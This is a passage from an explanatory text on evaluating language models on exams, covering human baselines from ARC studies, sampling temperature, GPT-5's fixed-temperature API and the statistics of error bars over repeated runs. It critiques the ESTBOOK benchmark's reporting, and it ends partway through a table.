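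### Puzzles that 1,729 people tried

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of puzzles with open answers. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, collected answers from 1,729 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant got five random puzzles and up to three attempts at each, and after every attempt they learned whether it was right. There were 400 training puzzles and 400 harder ones in the public evaluation set. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle:

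| Evaluation set | One attempt | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 95.8% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

With the same people, puzzles and number of attempts, the human score is either 64% or 99%, depending on how the results are combined. LeGris and colleagues label the 99% row "best" in their results table, which a reader could easily take for the best person's score, although the caption defines it correctly. No single person solved 99% of the puzzles, or even tried more than a handful. The best individual score would be useless here, because about a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried.

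LeGris and colleagues treat the average as a measure of performance, which they expect to change with pay, time pressure and the kind of people in the sample. They treat the 99% as evidence about competence, meaning whether people can solve these puzzles at all. More than 90% of the puzzles were each solved by at least three people, so a few lucky individuals can't explain the 99%. This is good evidence that the puzzles are fair, but a model that solves 80% of them has still done better than the typical participant.

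The ARC leaderboard lists human scores of 98% for the original puzzles and 100% for a newer set, ARC-AGI-2. This makes the newer puzzles look slightly easier for people, although the designers meant them to be harder. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* traces the two numbers to different definitions. The 98% is the score of one person, the better of two testers who tried all 100 private puzzles. The 100% means that at least two people, out of the nine or ten who usually tried each puzzle, solved at least part of it. On average, only about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the set used to score models, which puts the average tester at roughly 53% or lower. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average tester but 15 points below the leaderboard's human score.

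### Errors that more testers don't remove

A larger panel reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of recruiting the wrong people or testing them badly. If $\mu$ is the average the researchers want to know, the panel's average is

$$\bar{x}=\mu+b+e$$

where $e$ is the chance error, which typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $b$ is the bias, which stays the same however many testers there are. The confidence interval covers only $e$.

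In the ARC study, 946 people attempted the evaluation puzzles. Scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation much above 50, so the standard error of the average is at most about 1.6 points. But 242 of the participants dropped out before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would have been 55.9% if these people had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. They point out that both assumptions are unrealistic, but the 13-point range shows that not knowing why people left could matter more than chance.

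Which group the average describes depends on how the testers are recruited. Students who have just prepared for an exam know its question formats and have practised its tricks, so they represent applicants better than random adults do, though they may still differ from typical applicants in other ways. Five students from one strong university would probably beat the average SAT taker, and five native English speakers would beat most people who take the TOEFL. Friends or classmates may also resemble one another more than random students do, which makes the interval too narrow as well as centred on the wrong value.

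Preparation could push ESTBOOK's baseline in either direction. Students may score higher on an exam they have just studied for than they would have a year later, and lower than real applicants on the other exams. Tang and colleagues attribute the differences between their testers mainly to background knowledge, test-taking habits, fatigue and choice of strategy, and note that people's mistakes cluster around material they have practiced less. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation, and they have no experiment that separates the causes.

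Low motivation usually makes people score below their ability. An applicant has a university place at stake, while a tester may have nothing to lose by guessing on the last thirty questions. Payment helps only if it rewards the right behaviour. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 tests got a fee for showing up and $5 for each puzzle they solved, but they had 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of puzzles. As *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out, they could earn the most by giving up quickly on hard puzzles and moving on to easier ones. Their average score may therefore understate what they could have solved by persisting.

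Test conditions can shift the average even when the people stay the same. Kang and colleagues had participants answer questions about images under four conditions. In one, they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and in another, they read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked. The average was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second, and on one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Thirteen of the twenty models beat people who had only glimpsed the image, but only six beat people who had unlimited time. Exams don't restrict viewing time so severely, but the result suggests that ESTBOOK's missing time limit may matter.

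These biases can partly cancel out. A panel of unusually able but bored students might score close to the average applicant. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether this has happened, so they have to rely on what the researchers disclose about the testers.

### What to disclose about testers

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Its requirements for human baselines contain little that is specific to chemistry or biology, and they work just as well for exam questions. For each one, McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum and list what authors must add for full credit:

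| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The testers | number of people; their qualifications | how the researchers recruited them; any likely source of sampling bias |
| Their scores | suitable summary statistics, such as the mean | a measure of uncertainty; reasons for choosing these statistics; any important differences between the human test and the AI test |
| Test conditions | time allowed; resources such as internet access | what motivated the testers; time actually spent on a typical question; any problems during the test |

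The human and AI tests differ, for example, when people answer only some of the questions or only those in their own field. Researchers who have no human baseline should explain why and give readers something else to compare the model with. McCaslin and colleagues also want all of this in the report itself, even if someone else ran the human test and described it elsewhere.

ESTBOOK does reasonably well on the first two rows. Tang and colleagues give the number of students, their experience with the exams, and a mean and standard deviation for every question type, so readers can calculate the standard error. They miss the minimum on test conditions because they don't give the time allowed. They also don't say whether the students answered the same questions as the models. If the two sets differed, they would need to say so for full credit on the second row.

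Such gaps are common. Only one of the 101 papers that Kang and colleagues checked stated a time limit for its human testers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three large AI companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. Many of the recommended details appeared in only some of the reports, and a few appeared in none.

A panel can be fully documented and still give an imprecise baseline. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. However well it is documented, the average of five students on algebra has a standard error of 6.4 points. Even the invented example they use to illustrate good reporting, with fifteen experts and a mean of 62%, has a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%.

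None of their requirements covers publishing the testers' individual answers, which would be the most useful addition for a benchmark like ESTBOOK. LeGris and colleagues published every answer their participants submitted. With data like that, readers can calculate the average, best, majority and at-least-one scores, and check how many people answered each question.

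## Sampling temperature and its effect on exam answers

A model's exam score depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. ESTBOOK's results table averages each model's score over five temperatures, so interpreting these scores requires knowing how temperature affects exam answers.

### From logits to probabilities

Before each draw, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $l_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

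$$p_k=\frac{e^{l_k/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model is about to choose among three answer options with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and all other tokens are too unlikely to matter:

| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.9 | 69.6% | 22.9% | 7.5% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
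| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

If token A's logit is 1 higher than token B's, A is 2.7 times as likely as B at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and 148 times at 0.2. Lowering the temperature makes more likely tokens even more likely relative to less likely ones, but it never changes their order. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit.

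The formula doesn't depend on which option is right. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the chance of a correct answer from 67% to 99% if A is right, but cuts it from 24% to less than 1% if B is right.

On an exam with both kinds of question, these changes can cancel out. Suppose A is right on 42 of 100 such questions and B is right on the other 58. The expected accuracy is 42% at a temperature of 1, 43% at 0.5 and 42% at 0.2. The average hardly changes, but at 0.2 the model gets nearly every question either almost always right or almost always wrong.

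The balance between 42 and 58 is deliberate, and most exams won't have it. If A is right on 80 questions and B on 20, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the expected accuracy from 58% to 80%. A model that usually gives the right answer the highest probability, but still gives this much probability to other answers, should therefore do much better at a low temperature.

Accuracy can also stay the same because the model already gives one answer almost all of the probability. With logits of 8, 1 and 0, the top answer has a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature changes almost nothing.

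When the model writes out its working, temperature affects the sampling of every token. One letter may be almost certain by the time the response reaches "the answer is", but which letter depends on tokens sampled earlier, for example when the model picked an equation or copied a number from the question. The probabilities of the option letters alone therefore can't show how much temperature affects a step-by-step answer.

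Top-p sampling can also change the draw, because it removes the least likely tokens beforehand. With top-p at 0.95, the value in ESTBOOK's table of settings, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, then rescales them to 100%. In the example, all three options remain at a temperature of 1, because A and B together have only 91%. At a temperature of 0.5, C drops out, and at 0.2 only A is left, so the draw is no longer random.

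### A test with nine older models

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested how much temperature affects answers on multiple-choice exams. Their nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, came out between November 2022 and April 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The study used a large exam of 1,000 questions, 100 from each of ten sets, and a small exam with ten questions from each set. Five of the sets are the SAT and LSAT questions from AGIEval. At each temperature from 0.0 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, a model answered every question ten times, and its accuracy on a question was the share of those ten answers that were right.

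To save money, Renze and Guven ran only some of the possible combinations:

| Models | Prompts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | step-by-step | 1,000 |
| all nine | step-by-step | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | all five | 100 |

The five prompts told the model to give only the answer, to act as an expert, to recite relevant knowledge first, to think step by step, or to combine these techniques and add self-criticism. Each prompt included one solved example.

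None of the three experiments found that changing the temperature between 0.0 and 1.0 had a statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on the 1,000 questions, the p-value was 0.403, meaning that if temperature had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time.

The wording of the responses became more varied as the temperature rose, but the models apparently often reached the same answer choice through different reasoning. On most questions, a model was right either close to 0% or close to 100% of the time. This fits the explanation that temperature matters little when a model is already sure of its answer.

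### Why accuracy collapses above 1.0

Renze and Guven also tried higher temperatures with GPT-3.5. Its accuracy began to drop quickly above 1.0 and reached zero at around 1.6, where the text was incoherent.

A simple calculation shows how the drop can be so sudden. Suppose that at each step one token is sensible and has a logit of 20, while 50,000 others have a logit of 0 and would ruin the response. These numbers are invented, and real responses can survive an odd word, but the pattern is similar:

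| Temperature | Chance of a bad token at each step | Chance that 100 tokens are all sensible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1.3 | 1.0% | 36% |
| 1.6 | 15.7% | practically zero |

Each bad token is extremely unlikely on its own, but there are many of them, and a long response involves many chances to draw one. Top-p sampling can delay the collapse by removing these tokens before each draw.

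### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

A non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, and the test Renze and Guven used, the Kruskal-Wallis test, was poor at detecting small effects here. It ranks the accuracies from all eleven temperatures together and checks whether some temperatures tend to get higher ranks. The test assumes that each temperature has its own independent sample of questions, but Renze and Guven used the same questions at every temperature.

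This matters because questions vary widely in difficulty. The test treats this variation as noise, which could hide an effect of temperature. But the variation is the same at every temperature, so comparing each question with itself across temperatures would cancel it out.

Seven of the nine models compared have p-values above 0.95, which indicates a problem with the test. If its assumptions held and temperature had no effect, only about one in twenty p-values should be that high. A paired test, which compares each question with itself at different temperatures, would have been more sensitive. Accuracy also declined gradually for most of the models as the temperature rose, so a small real effect is quite possible, though a large one is unlikely for most of them.

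The test found significant differences between temperatures for GPT-3.5 on two of the ten question sets, LSAT analytical reasoning (p below 0.001) and SAT Math (p = 0.019). A follow-up analysis traced both to the difference between a temperature of 0.0 and all the others. At 0.0 the model tended to get a question right either on every attempt or on none, while at higher temperatures it got some attempts right and others wrong. Average accuracy over all questions stayed similar.

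A test can find a difference between two groups with the same average because it compares ranks. Take ten questions on which a model scores as follows:

- At a temperature of 0.0, it is right on all ten attempts for three questions and on none for the other seven, so the average is 30%.
- At 0.5, it is right on three of ten attempts for every question, so the average is again 30%.

Ranking all twenty results from lowest to highest, with ties sharing their average rank, gives the seven zeros a rank of 4, the ten results of 30% a rank of 12.5 and the three perfect results a rank of 19. The average rank is 8.5 for the first group and 12.5 for the second. With 100 questions in each group instead of ten, a proportionally equal gap would be highly significant.

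The two exceptions show that temperature can affect which questions a model gets right, but not that GPT-3.5 was better at SAT Math at one temperature than at another. Anyone who uses a model's answers to identify particular questions, such as those that are hard for both people and models, could get a different list at 0.0 than at 0.7.

Renze and Guven recommend a temperature of 0.0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce and did not reduce accuracy in their tests. This suits someone who wants one stable answer. But a score at 0.0 measures how often the model reaches the right answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, which isn't quite what a user gets from a product that samples at a higher temperature.

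None of the nine models is a reasoning model, so the results may not carry over to GPT-5 or its successors. A long chain of thought contains thousands of sampled tokens, any of which can introduce a mistake, but later steps can also correct mistakes, so temperature could have a larger or smaller effect than in the older models. Renze and Guven also cite earlier studies that did find effects on some tasks, including code generation and engineering exams.

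### What an average over five temperatures estimates

Let $a(\tau)$ be a model's expected accuracy in a run at temperature $\tau$. A mean over one run at each of ESTBOOK's five temperatures estimates

$$\bar{a}=\frac{a(0.2)+a(0.5)+a(0.7)+a(0.9)+a(1.0)}{5}$$

For the question with logits of 2, 1 and 0, where A is the right answer, this comes to 79.8%. The model's real chance of getting it right ranges from 66.5% to 99.3%, depending on the temperature. It is 79.8% at a temperature of about 0.64, which none of the five runs used.

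The best reason for averaging like this is that any single temperature is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's default was 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and 1.0 for GPT-4, and Renze and Guven found no explanation for either value or for the change. They also note that OpenAI called its choice of temperatures for GPT-4's benchmark tests a "best-guess". Averaging over a range fixed in advance also prevents researchers from trying several temperatures and reporting the one that makes a favoured model look best.

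But the choice of temperature range also affects the average. ESTBOOK's five temperatures lean towards the upper end, with three at 0.7 or above. If one of them had been 1.6, a model like GPT-3.5 would have scored about zero in that run and lost roughly a fifth of its average, without being any worse at algebra.

The average across temperatures also doesn't describe a setting anyone uses. A student who asks a model for help gets an answer at one temperature, usually one the company chose. Several runs at the default temperature are more informative about how well a model does in normal use.

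The spread between the five runs is also hard to interpret, because it mixes the effect of temperature with chance. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation that chance alone produces between runs at the same temperature, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same at all five. With one run at each, the expected value of the squared standard deviation $s^2$ of the five scores is

$$E[s^2]=\sigma^2+\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(a(\tau_i)-\bar{a}\bigr)^2$$

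The second term is the contribution of temperature. If chance produces a standard deviation of 2 points, and expected accuracy is 80%, 79%, 78%, 77% and 76% from the lowest temperature to the highest, then the two terms are 4 and 2.5, and the five scores will typically have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A model that is unaffected by temperature, but whose runs vary a little more by chance, would produce the same standard deviation.

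Five runs at a temperature of 0.7 would estimate $a(0.7)$, and their standard deviation would reflect only chance. Repeating runs makes the average more precise whether or not the temperature is fixed, but the reader knows exactly which condition the average belongs to only if it is fixed. Runs at a single temperature can't show whether the result would hold at another.

Publishing the five scores separately would remove much of the ambiguity without requiring new runs. If the scores fell steadily as temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, temperature would be a likely cause, whereas an irregular pattern would look more like chance. Two or three runs at each temperature would be even better, because differences between runs at the same temperature directly measure chance variation.

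If ESTBOOK's models behave like the nine older ones, temperature has very little effect on their average scores. It matters more for models whose temperature the researchers may not have been able to set.

### Models that fix the temperature

Researchers usually send questions to a commercial model through the company's programming interface (API), which accepts settings such as the temperature along with the prompt. For GPT-5, OpenAI's API accepts only a temperature of 1. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported setting the temperature to 0.1 for gpt-5-nano, the smallest version, and getting the error "Only the default (1) value is supported."

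Another thread on the forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes the same error for a temperature of 0.2, one of ESTBOOK's five. The suggested solution is to omit the setting so that the model runs at its default temperature.

Braintrust, a company whose software developers use to test prompts, has a help page on which models accept the setting:

| Model | Does the interface accept a temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 Pro | no |
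| GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5 models | only with reasoning effort set to "none" |

Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In its guide to GPT-5's new controls, OpenAI gives "medium" as the default and offers a "minimal" setting with few or no reasoning tokens. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lets developers change the effort in the middle of a conversation.

Changing the reasoning effort on exam questions is not a substitute for changing the temperature, because higher effort gives the model more working to base its answer on, while temperature only affects how the software samples from the model's probabilities. Averaging scores over several effort levels would therefore be like averaging the scores of people who had different amounts of time to think.

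Some software ignores an unsupported temperature setting without an error message. Braintrust, for example, removes the temperature from requests to models that don't accept it, so the request succeeds but the setting has no effect. A researcher who tests such a model at five temperatures could therefore get five runs at the default without realizing it. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspects that OpenAI's interface might do something similar for GPT-5.1 and later models, but also considers it possible that the setting now works.

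The effect of temperature is easier to test on reasoning models with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, because researchers can run them on their own machines and control the sampling.

### ESTBOOK's conflicting settings

The results table in Tang, Sundar and colleagues' *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), the later version of the ESTBOOK paper, refers to five temperatures, but the appendix gives 0.7 for all experiments. Neither description can be literally true of the standard GPT-5 model, because the interface would have rejected 0.7 and four of the five temperatures.

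There are a few ways in which the GPT-5 runs could have happened:

- Tang and colleagues may have used gpt-5-chat-latest, a chat version of the model. A developer in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that it accepts a temperature but no reasoning effort.
- They may have left the setting out for GPT-5 only, without mentioning the exception in the table.
- Software between them and OpenAI may have removed it.

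The first possibility would help explain GPT-5's poor results in ESTBOOK, since the chat version may not do the long reasoning that makes the standard model strong. In the other two cases, GPT-5's scores would be averages of five runs at a temperature of 1, while other models' scores are averages over five different temperatures. In the three-option example, that difference alone would put GPT-5 13 points behind an identical model when A is the right answer, although real differences are probably much smaller.

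The paper's first version doesn't mention averaging over runs, and its table of settings also lists a temperature of 0.7. As in the follow-up experiment, the later version's main results table seems to reuse the earlier GPT-4V runs. Across eleven of the SAT and GRE question types, with three prompts each, 32 of the model's 33 scores are the same in both versions. The exception is SAT English conventions with tree-of-thought prompting, where the score fell from 97.3% to 81.3%.

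Reusing scores for the same model is reasonable. However, the later version also seems to reuse scores for models that it replaced. Here are some results for GPT-4o in the first version and GPT-5 in the later one:

| Question type | Few-shot: GPT-4o | Few-shot: GPT-5 | Chain-of-thought: GPT-4o | Chain-of-thought: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT algebra | 31.7 | 31.7 | 55.6 | 53.2 |
| SAT data analysis | 60.3 | 60.3 | 83.0 | 78.2 |
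| GRE reading comprehension | 83.6 | 83.6 | 89.0 | 87.1 |
| GRE numeric entry | 28.7 | 28.7 | 35.3 | 33.9 |
| GRE data interpretation | 32.7 | 32.7 | 37.3 | 36.5 |

On eight of the eleven question types, GPT-5's few-shot score is the same as GPT-4o's in the first version. On at least ten of the eleven, the few-shot scores of Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 match those of the models they replaced. Different models can't plausibly agree to a tenth of a point this often. Most likely, the table still has the old models' few-shot scores under the new models' names.

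If the 31.7% on SAT algebra is GPT-4o's score, ESTBOOK doesn't show that GPT-5 with few-shot prompting scored 23.4 points below the students. The 44.4-point difference between the few-shot and tree-of-thought scores reported for GPT-5 would also be partly a difference between two models.

Tang and colleagues may have rerun five models at several temperatures, with two of the three prompts, and kept the older scores for everything else. The table would then mix runs at 0.7 with averages over five temperatures, and both descriptions would be partly right, which would explain much of the conflict about temperatures. The chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought scores of the four new models differ from those of their predecessors. These scores also changed for Qwen-VL-Max, which appears in both versions. Its chain-of-thought score on SAT algebra went from 52.7% to 50.1%, while its few-shot score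 stayed at 35.8%.

This reconstruction isn't certain. The later version also reports standard deviations, which require repeated runs, so the scores in the first version may already have been averages that the paper didn't describe as such. The individual runs, labelled with the model name and temperature that the software sent, would show whether the reconstruction is correct.

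## Averaging over repeated runs and the uncertainty that remains

Ku's LSAT study contains two scores for Claude Opus 4 on the same 77 questions. In the main test, with one response per question, the model got 76 right, or 98.7%. In a separate experiment, Ku collected five responses per question, and the first response was right on only 72, or 93.5%. Ku mentions no difference between the two set-ups apart from the number of responses. Claude tied with GPT-5 in the main test and with QwQ-32B, a weaker model, in the second experiment.

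On the 1,037 older questions, the same two experiments gave 97.9% and 97.1%, a difference of eight questions, or less than one percentage point.

Averaging a model's score over several runs reduces the effect of chance differences between runs, but not the effect of which questions happened to be on the exam, which can be larger.

### Why runs differ, even at a temperature of 0

Most of the variation between runs comes from random sampling. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice the text often differs.

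The reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004 and rounds this to 1000, so adding another 4 also leaves 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

A company's server processes many users' requests in batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation at temperature 0 to the size of these batches. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore change a model's logits very slightly. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then continues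 from a different word.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original.

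Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how rounding affects test scores. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that Ku also tested. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve set-ups was 9.2 points on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, but only 1.0 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the variation nearly disappeared on both.

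The shorter test accounts for only part of that difference. If the model had been equally unsure of its answers on both tests, using 30 problems instead of 500 would have made the standard deviation about four times as large, rather than nine. The model was probably also less sure of its answers on the competition problems, so small changes had more effect.

### Is a gap of four questions just chance?

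In the five-response experiment, Claude gave the same answer all five times on 73 of the 77 LSAT questions. If only the other four were uncertain, the gap would require all four to go from right to wrong, which has a probability of less than 1%. Some of the 73 were probably uncertain too, and Claude's gap is the largest among eight models, so chance is a more plausible explanation than this calculation suggests. But the results on the older questions also suggest a difference in the set-up.

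When five answers to a question are not all the same, at least four of the ten possible pairs among them differ. (The minimum occurs when one answer disagrees with the other four.) Two of the five samples should therefore differ, on average, on at least 40% of the questions without a unanimous answer. Ku also repeated the main test with the answer options in a different order, which shows how much the answers changed there:

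| Model | Older questions without a unanimous answer | Expected minimum difference between two samples | Questions that changed between right and wrong in the repeated main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75 | 30 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 34 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 26 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 21 | 25 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 75 | 30 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 115 | 46 | 64 |

The last column doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, but these are rare for models this accurate. The two experiments agree for the three models with published weights, in the bottom rows. The other three models' answers varied much more in the five-response experiment. Some setting probably differed, such as the amount of reasoning or the length limit. Claude's drop from 98.7% to 93.5% may therefore be partly due to a change in set-up, and averaging over more runs would not remove that effect.

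### The variance of an averaged score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The score then varies because another draw could have contained easier or harder questions, and because the model could have answered the same questions differently.

Let $p_j$ be the model's chance of answering question $j$ correctly, and suppose it answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times.

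1. The model's average score on question $j$ is $p_j$ in expectation. Chance gives it a variance of $p_j(1-p_j)/K$, because averaging $K$ independent answers divides the variance by $K$.
2. Let $V$ be the variance of $p_j$ between questions, and $W$ the average of $p_j(1-p_j)$ over all questions.
3. For a randomly drawn question, the two sources of variance add up to $V+W/K$.
4. Averaging over $n$ independently drawn questions divides the total by $n$:

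$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{V+W/K}{n}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the part from $V$ data noise and the part from $W$ prediction noise. More questions reduce both, while more runs reduce only prediction noise.

If a model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, $W$ is zero and repeating the test doesn't reduce the uncertainty. If it has a 50% chance of getting each question right, $V$ is zero and repeating the test reduces the uncertainty as much as asking an equal number of new questions.

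Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then $V$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. On a test of 100 questions, this gives:

| Runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
| unlimited | 2.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of $W$, even though it would take fewer runs than averaging. On a true/false test where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a temperature of 0 would turn every chance above 50% into certain success and every chance below it into certain failure. $W$ would fall to zero, but $V$ would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. Every run would give the same score, but the standard error on 100 questions would still be 5.0 points, and more runs would not reduce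 it.

### GPT-5 on SAT algebra

Tang and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 53.2% on ESTBOOK's 243 SAT algebra questions using chain-of-thought prompting, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over five runs. These numbers are enough to estimate both parts of the variance.

For answers that are either right or wrong, $V+W$ equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the expected accuracy. One run therefore has a standard error of

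$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.532\times 0.468}{243}}\approx 3.2\text{ points}$$

The 2.5 points estimate the part that comes from $W$, since the questions were the same in every run. The part that comes from $V$ is then

$$\sqrt{3.2^2-2.5^2}\approx 2.0\text{ points}$$

and with five runs the standard error is

$$\sqrt{2.0^2+\frac{2.5^2}{5}}\approx 2.3\text{ points}$$

| Runs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
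| 1 | 3.2 | ±6.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | ±4.5 |
| 20 | 2.1 | ±4.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | ±3.9 |

Tang and colleagues reduced their standard error a fair amount by running the model five times, but another 95 runs would have reduced it only a little more. Even with unlimited runs, they would have needed at least 970 questions, four times as many as they had, to reduce it to 1.0.

If the claim concerns only these 243 questions, $V$ drops out and the standard error of the five-run average is $2.5/\sqrt{5}\approx 1.1$ points. This measures how much the score would vary if the experiment were repeated, but not the uncertainty about how good GPT-5 is at SAT algebra in general.

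The calculation assumes that the spread across ESTBOOK's five temperatures is due to chance alone. If temperature affected the scores, $W$ is smaller than estimated and $V$ is larger, so the lower limit is between 2.0 and 3.2 points. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate because it comes from only five runs. The data are compatible with a true value of 1.5 points, which would make the lower limit 2.8 points.

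Other rows in the results give reason to doubt the assumption. If the model answers the questions independently, chance alone can't produce a standard deviation between runs above $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}$, because $V$ can't be negative. For algebra this maximum is 3.2 points, so the reported 2.5 is possible. Llama 4 Scout with tree-of-thought prompting averaged 66.7% on the 1,048 IELTS listening questions that involve completing notes or labelling diagrams. The maximum there is 1.5 points, but the reported standard deviation is 5.0.

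The spread across five runs can exceed the true spread by chance, but it is unlikely to be three times as large. Temperature may have had a real effect on Llama 4 Scout, or each run may have used only some of the questions. Either would also affect the interpretation of the 2.5 points for GPT-5.

### Five runs and five people

ESTBOOK lists standard deviations for the students and the models side by side. On algebra they are 14.2 points for the students and 2.5 for GPT-5 with chain-of-thought prompting. Across all 29 question types, the medians are 5.5 and 1.3. The student and model figures measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-5 is more consistent than people.

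The 2.5 points describe how much one model's score varies across repeated runs of the same test, whereas the 14.2 points describe how much five people's scores differ from one another, partly because of luck. Memory aside, a student who took the same algebra test five times might also get nearly the same score each time. No student did this, so ESTBOOK has no human figure that corresponds to the model's 2.5.

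The closest counterpart to the students' 14.2-point spread would be the spread between models. With chain-of-thought prompting, the six models' algebra scores range from 44.0% to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Even this comparison is loose, because the researchers chose the six commercial models rather than sampling them at random.

Tang and colleagues attribute the models' variability to random sampling, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and fragile intermediate reasoning. But prompt wording can't explain the standard deviations in this table if each comes from five runs with the same prompt.

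The two standard deviations also lead to different kinds of standard error. The students' standard error of 6.4 points reflects uncertainty about the average of students like these, while GPT-5's 1.1 points reflects uncertainty about this one model's average on these questions. More runs of GPT-5 reduce only its own standard error and leave the students' margin of ±17.6 points unchanged.

If the students and the model answered the same questions, the choice of questions matters less for the gap between them, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question, then the standard error of those differences. In an example with two models whose scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the gap by a third.

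The benefit could be smaller when comparing a model with a group of people. On the GRE questions that Tang and colleagues sorted by official difficulty or number of blanks, students did clearly worse as the questions got harder, but the models showed no clear decline. A set of questions that is hard for people may therefore not be hard for GPT-5.

### Questions that share a passage

The variance formula assumes that questions are independent. Reading tests violate this assumption because several questions refer to the same passage. If the passage covers a familiar subject or makes a confusing argument, all of its questions become easier or harder together for the model. Twenty-eight questions about four passages therefore provide less information than 28 questions about 28 passages.

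For passages with $m$ questions each, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the model's chances of success on two questions about the same passage. The variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{V\,[1+(m-1)\rho]+W/K}{n}$$

With seven questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the factor in square brackets is 2.2. The choice of questions therefore adds about as much uncertainty with 28 questions as it would with 13 independent ones. More runs don't reduce this uncertainty, because the factor applies to $V$.

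Miller compared standard errors with and without this correction on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
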